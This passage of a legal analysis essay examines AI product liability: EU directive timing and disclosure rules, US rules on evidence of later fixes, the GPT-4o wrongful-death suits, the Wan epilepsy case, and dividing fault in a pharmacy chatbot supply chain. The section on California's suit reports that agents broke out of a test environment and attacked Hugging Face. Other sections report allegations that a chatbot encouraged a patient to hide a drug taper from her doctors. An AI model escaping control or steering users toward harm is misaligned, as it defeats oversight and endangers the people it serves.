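The developer's liability may also depend on whether it consented to the fine-tuning. Under the Directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. The vendor can argue that a company selling a fine-tuning service authorises the fine-tuning. The developer can cite a recital under which merely making a connection between products technically possible is not consent, but that recital concerns adding components and services. Retraining a model through the developer's own paid service looks much more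 like authorised modification. A developer that only published its weights would have a better argument that it did not consent.

### A model released before December 2026 and updated later

The EU's 1985 product liability directive continues to apply to products placed on the market before the new one takes effect. For example, a chatbot might be released in November 2026, before the new directive takes effect, and injure someone in February 2027, after it does.

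| What happened in January 2027 | Directive that probably applies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1985 |
| A minor update | 1985 |
| A substantial modification | 2024 |
| The launch of a separate new product | 2024 |

The result for a substantial modification depends on two recitals. One treats a substantially modified product as new, and the other dates the new product from the modification, including when the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. A defendant could dispute this reading because the article on the Directive's scope doesn't mention modifications. But the article on time limits supports the claimant, because it also restarts those limits after a substantial modification.

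Claimants will usually want the 2024 directive to apply. The older law had no equivalent of the new disclosure rules, and it was unclear whether it covered software as a product. But a claimant may face a circular problem. To benefit from the disclosure rules, she may have to show that the January update increased the risk, and she may need the company's logs and old weights to show this.

The time limits are long compared with the life of a model. A claimant has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market or was substantially modified, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A company that deletes a model's weights when it retires the model could therefore face a claim years later and be unable to use a replay in its defence.

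### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Four rules in the Directive make this easier:

- **Disclosure.** Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
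- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A product without legally required logging breaks such rules.
- **Presumed causation.** If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
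- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. In the pharmacy case, liver damage is a typical result of advice to take two products containing paracetamol, so the customer could concentrate on proving the defect. She wouldn't have to explain how B's weights produced the reply.

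These rules help a claimant less when the old version is gone. The duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which may not include weights that the vendor overwrote before she sued. National law determines whether a court can punish the vendor for overwriting them, and it also governs requests for evidence from companies she hasn't sued. She therefore has a reason to sue the developer and the vendor together.

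It is also unclear whether a court could order a replay under the Directive. According to a recital, the defendant may have to create documents by compiling or classifying available evidence, but running B another 500 times produces new evidence. The customer might do better to ask for access to B itself, with an independent expert running the tests in confidence.

### Using a later fix as evidence

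The customer's lawyer would want to tell the court that the vendor started filtering out replies about doses a week after the harm. Under the EU directive, a court must consider a manufacturer's recall or other safety intervention, but the intervention doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. The filter would therefore be one piece of evidence among others.

US law restricts such evidence more. *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies in federal courts. The equivalent in California's state courts is section 1151, which FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025) reproduces.

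| | Federal Rule 407 | California section 1151 |
|---|---|---|
| A later fix as proof of negligence | Excluded | Excluded |
| A later fix as proof of a product defect under strict liability | Excluded | Allowed |
| A later fix as proof that a precaution was feasible | Allowed if the defendant disputes feasibility | Case law allows it for purposes other than negligence or culpable conduct |
| A change made before the injury | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

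California treats strict liability differently because of *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, a 1974 decision of its Supreme Court. In 1964 a Scout vehicle fell 500 feet into a canyon, seriously injuring a passenger. He claimed that the aluminium gearbox had broken from metal fatigue, while the manufacturer claimed it broke on impact. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer began making the gearbox from malleable iron. The jury heard about this change and awarded him $700,000.

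The court upheld the award. Section 1151 excludes evidence of later precautions when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", and a claimant in a strict liability case has to prove neither. The court also doubted that admitting such evidence would discourage repairs. It reasoned that a company that makes tens of thousands of vehicles wouldn't leave a known defect in all of them, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial.

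Justice Clark dissented, arguing that placing a defective product on the market breaks a legal duty and so is culpable conduct. He also thought the evidence of a later change proved little, because car makers change hundreds of things every year for reasons such as cost and looks. But a jury that hears about only one change may take it as a confession. The first jury had been unable to agree, and in his view the constant emphasis on the new gearbox had affected the second verdict.

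The rule still excludes such evidence in Californian negligence cases. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Client Alert* (2014) describes a jeweller who sued a shopping centre over its security and could not use evidence that the centre later hired a security service. Similarly, a customer who sued the pharmacy chain for not having a pharmacist check the chatbot's answers could not use evidence that the chain later introduced such checks.

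The federal rule has two justifications. One is that a repair isn't an admission of fault. Its drafters quote an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The other, which they found more persuasive, is that the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer. Claimants answer that a prompt fix is often the clearest evidence that a safer design was possible, and that a company shouldn't be able to hide it from the jury.

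*Ault*'s argument about incentives is stronger for AI than it was for gearboxes, because a provider with one model serving millions of people has strong reasons to repair it, even if a court might admit the repair as evidence. Clark's doubts about what a change proves are also stronger, because providers update their systems so often that an update will follow almost any harm. US courts also disagree about whether the exclusion covers changes that a company made without knowing of the injury, and many model updates must be of this kind.

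A replay avoids part of this dispute. An expert could build a simple filter similar to the vendor's, and the customer could show that B gives the advice in 10% of runs, and in 3% with the filter, without mentioning that the vendor installed one. This would show more directly and precisely than the vendor's decision to install a filter that the precaution was feasible and how much it would have helped.

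Even a company with little reason to fear making a repair may be afraid to keep the old version, since a claimant could test it in court. The exclusionary rule doesn't address this incentive, so duties to preserve old versions are likely to matter more for AI than the rules on admitting evidence of later repairs.

### The GPT-4o lawsuits

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. He paused the cases until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, based on the claimants' motion. Five of those eight are about deaths, and two involve minors.

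Some claims are about a change between versions. Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. His account could support a claim that OpenAI should have warned users about the change. To test that claim, he would need to know which versions answered him before and after his conversations changed.

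| Question | What courts have decided |
|---|---|
| Can related cases proceed together? | Yes, for the 12 coordinated cases |
| Is a chatbot a product? | No final ruling in the GPT-4o cases |
| Did GPT-4o cause any of the deaths? | No finding |
| Must OpenAI preserve GPT-4o's weights for testing? | No published ruling appears to exist |

Whether a chatbot is a product is disputed in the US. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service. If a court accepted that it isn't a product, claimants could lose their strict liability claims, and with them the benefit of *Ault*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another chatbot, a federal court in Florida let claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. National Law Review reads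 the court's decision as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, considers the question still open.

The causal question can differ between two deaths attributed to the same model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025, and both estates sued OpenAI, Adams's in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the federal case. Without deciding either question, he reasoned that whether GPT-4o encourages harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encourages self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's.

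The two courts may also treat later fixes differently. Adams's estate could try to use ChatGPT's October 2025 update for people in distress to prove a design defect under *Ault*, while Rule 407 would prevent Soelberg's estate from using it for that purpose in federal court. OpenAI could object in both courts that the update changed GPT-5, a different model.

### The Wan case

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with epilepsy, died on or about 12 February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan that cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, and that it at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, they claim negligence, defective design and practising medicine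 without a licence. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after Wan's death. The company also said newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

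This reply is relevant to whether ChatGPT's users face the same risk today. It could also matter if the parents asked a court to order GPT-4o's withdrawal, since OpenAI has already withdrawn it. It doesn't address which snapshot of GPT-4o answered Wan in January and February, whether that version was defective, whether OpenAI should have withdrawn it sooner, or whether OpenAI still has the weights.

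The claim about newer models could even help Wan's parents. GPT-5 had been available since August 2025, so if it already handled such conversations better in January 2026, OpenAI was offering a safer alternative while still offering GPT-4o. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* reports that the family cites OpenAI's October 2025 finding that GPT-5 was safer in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance. That finding predates Wan's death, so neither Rule 407 nor section 1151 would exclude it as a later fix. But the finding doesn't show how GPT-5 would have answered questions about reducing a seizure drug. Replaying Wan's messages on both models would be much better evidence.

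The timing of the withdrawal makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) reported the decision in January, before Wan died, so the death can't have prompted it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and companies often retire unpopular models for reasons unrelated to safety. The parents may find it more useful that OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back after users protested. This shows that OpenAI could run ChatGPT without the model six months before Wan died. OpenAI's best answer is that some users had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o, including for creative work.

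Wan's parents have another argument that doesn't depend on any later version. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave, doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the complaint's argument that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. The copyright rule is reasonable evidence that OpenAI could write a firmer medical rule, but not that its models would have followed it. OpenAI could also argue that medical questions need more flexibility than copyright. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and a strict ban could block useful answers to many of them.

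Causation would be hard to prove even with a perfect replay. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* describes as a recognised complication of epilepsy. The parents have to prove that stopping the drug contributed to their daughter's death and that ChatGPT's advice contributed to her stopping. Her chat history can help with the second point. The New York Times found that she expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times, so there were many occasions when a different answer might have changed her mind.

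### California's suit over models still in testing

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which began when agents broke out of a test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the public knows only that one of the two models involved was a version of GPT-5.6 and the other was a more capable pre-release model.

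Ordinary product liability is a poor fit for an unreleased model. California's strict liability rule applies to articles that a manufacturer places on the market. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service includes its first commercial use in the EU, even by a company that made it for itself, so some internal uses there might count, but a test run only in the US would not. The directive also compensates only natural persons, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't claim under it.

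California instead relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety and of testing dangerous agents without adequate controls. It cites OpenAI's report that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

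Because these claims concern how OpenAI tested its models, the state may not have to show which of the two models caused the attack. It could win by proving that the environment was unsafe for testing either one. Attribution could still affect the remedy. If only the pre-release model could have escaped, an order covering every model would be harder to justify than one covering models above a certain capability level.

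OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company also pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Later safeguards don't settle whether the July tests were adequately secure, but they could reduce the need for a court order. No court has ruled on the allegations.

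### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

In the pharmacy case, four companies could blame one another.

| Company | Best argument | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of A | A nearly always referred such questions to a pharmacist, until the vendor's training weakened that habit | A already contained the false belief about the cold remedy, and its caution may not have survived even harmless fine-tuning |
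| Vendor of B | It trained on ordinary customer conversations and reasonably relied on A's safety training | It chose the data and released B without a filter or a test of questions about doses |
| Host | It ran the files it received and had no say in their content | It may have lowered the numerical precision, added its own filter or had a serving fault |
| Pharmacy chain | It trained nothing and couldn't inspect the weights | It offered the chatbot to customers who would expect a pharmacy's advice to be safe |

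Under the EU directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them, so she doesn't have to work out each company's share. None of them can use a contract to limit what it owes her. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law.

The vendor is liable as the manufacturer of the chatbot. The developer is liable if its model is a defective component that made the chatbot defective, but it has a defence if the defect comes from the vendor's design or instructions. The chain counts as a manufacturer if it presents the chatbot as its own by putting its name on it. If the chain is just a distributor, it is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the chain fails to identify one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request.

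The host's liability is less clear. The Directive treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform a function without it, which covers hosting a chatbot. But the host is liable only if its service was defective and made the chatbot defective. A log showing that the host ran B unchanged and at the agreed precision would be a strong defence.

If the vendor compensates the customer and then seeks a contribution from the developer, the harmless-data control (A fine-tuned on harmless conversations) could show how much of the compensation is in dispute. Suppose the compensation is €50,000 and a court divides it according to how much each company contributed to B's harmful-reply rate of 10%. The developer would accept responsibility only for A's original 2%, or €10,000. The vendor would want the developer's share to be based on the control's full harmful-reply rate.

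| Rate after harmless fine-tuning | Developer's share, as the developer sees it | Developer's share, as the vendor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2/10, or €10,000 | 9/10, or €45,000 |
| 3% | 2/10, or €10,000 | 3/10, or €15,000 |

If harmless fine-tuning gives a rate of 9%, the companies' positions differ by €35,000, and the court has to decide who should bear the risk that A was fragile. If it gives 3%, they differ by €5,000, and the companies have little reason not to settle. The Directive doesn't prescribe such a formula, and a court could give more weight to which company had the better chance to prevent the harm. The vendor could have tested B on questions about doses before release, whereas the developer may never have seen B.

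The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If A was such software, the vendor that built a commercial product on it would be liable to the customer, rather than A's developer. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers would struggle to rely on this exemption.

The customer can also receive less if she was at fault. The Directive allows this, and in 1978 the Supreme Court of California extended comparative fault, which divides the loss according to each side's fault, to strict product liability. The companies might argue that she should have read the packets, both of which listed paracetamol. She could reply that she asked the pharmacy's chatbot because she wasn't sure, and it told her she could take both.
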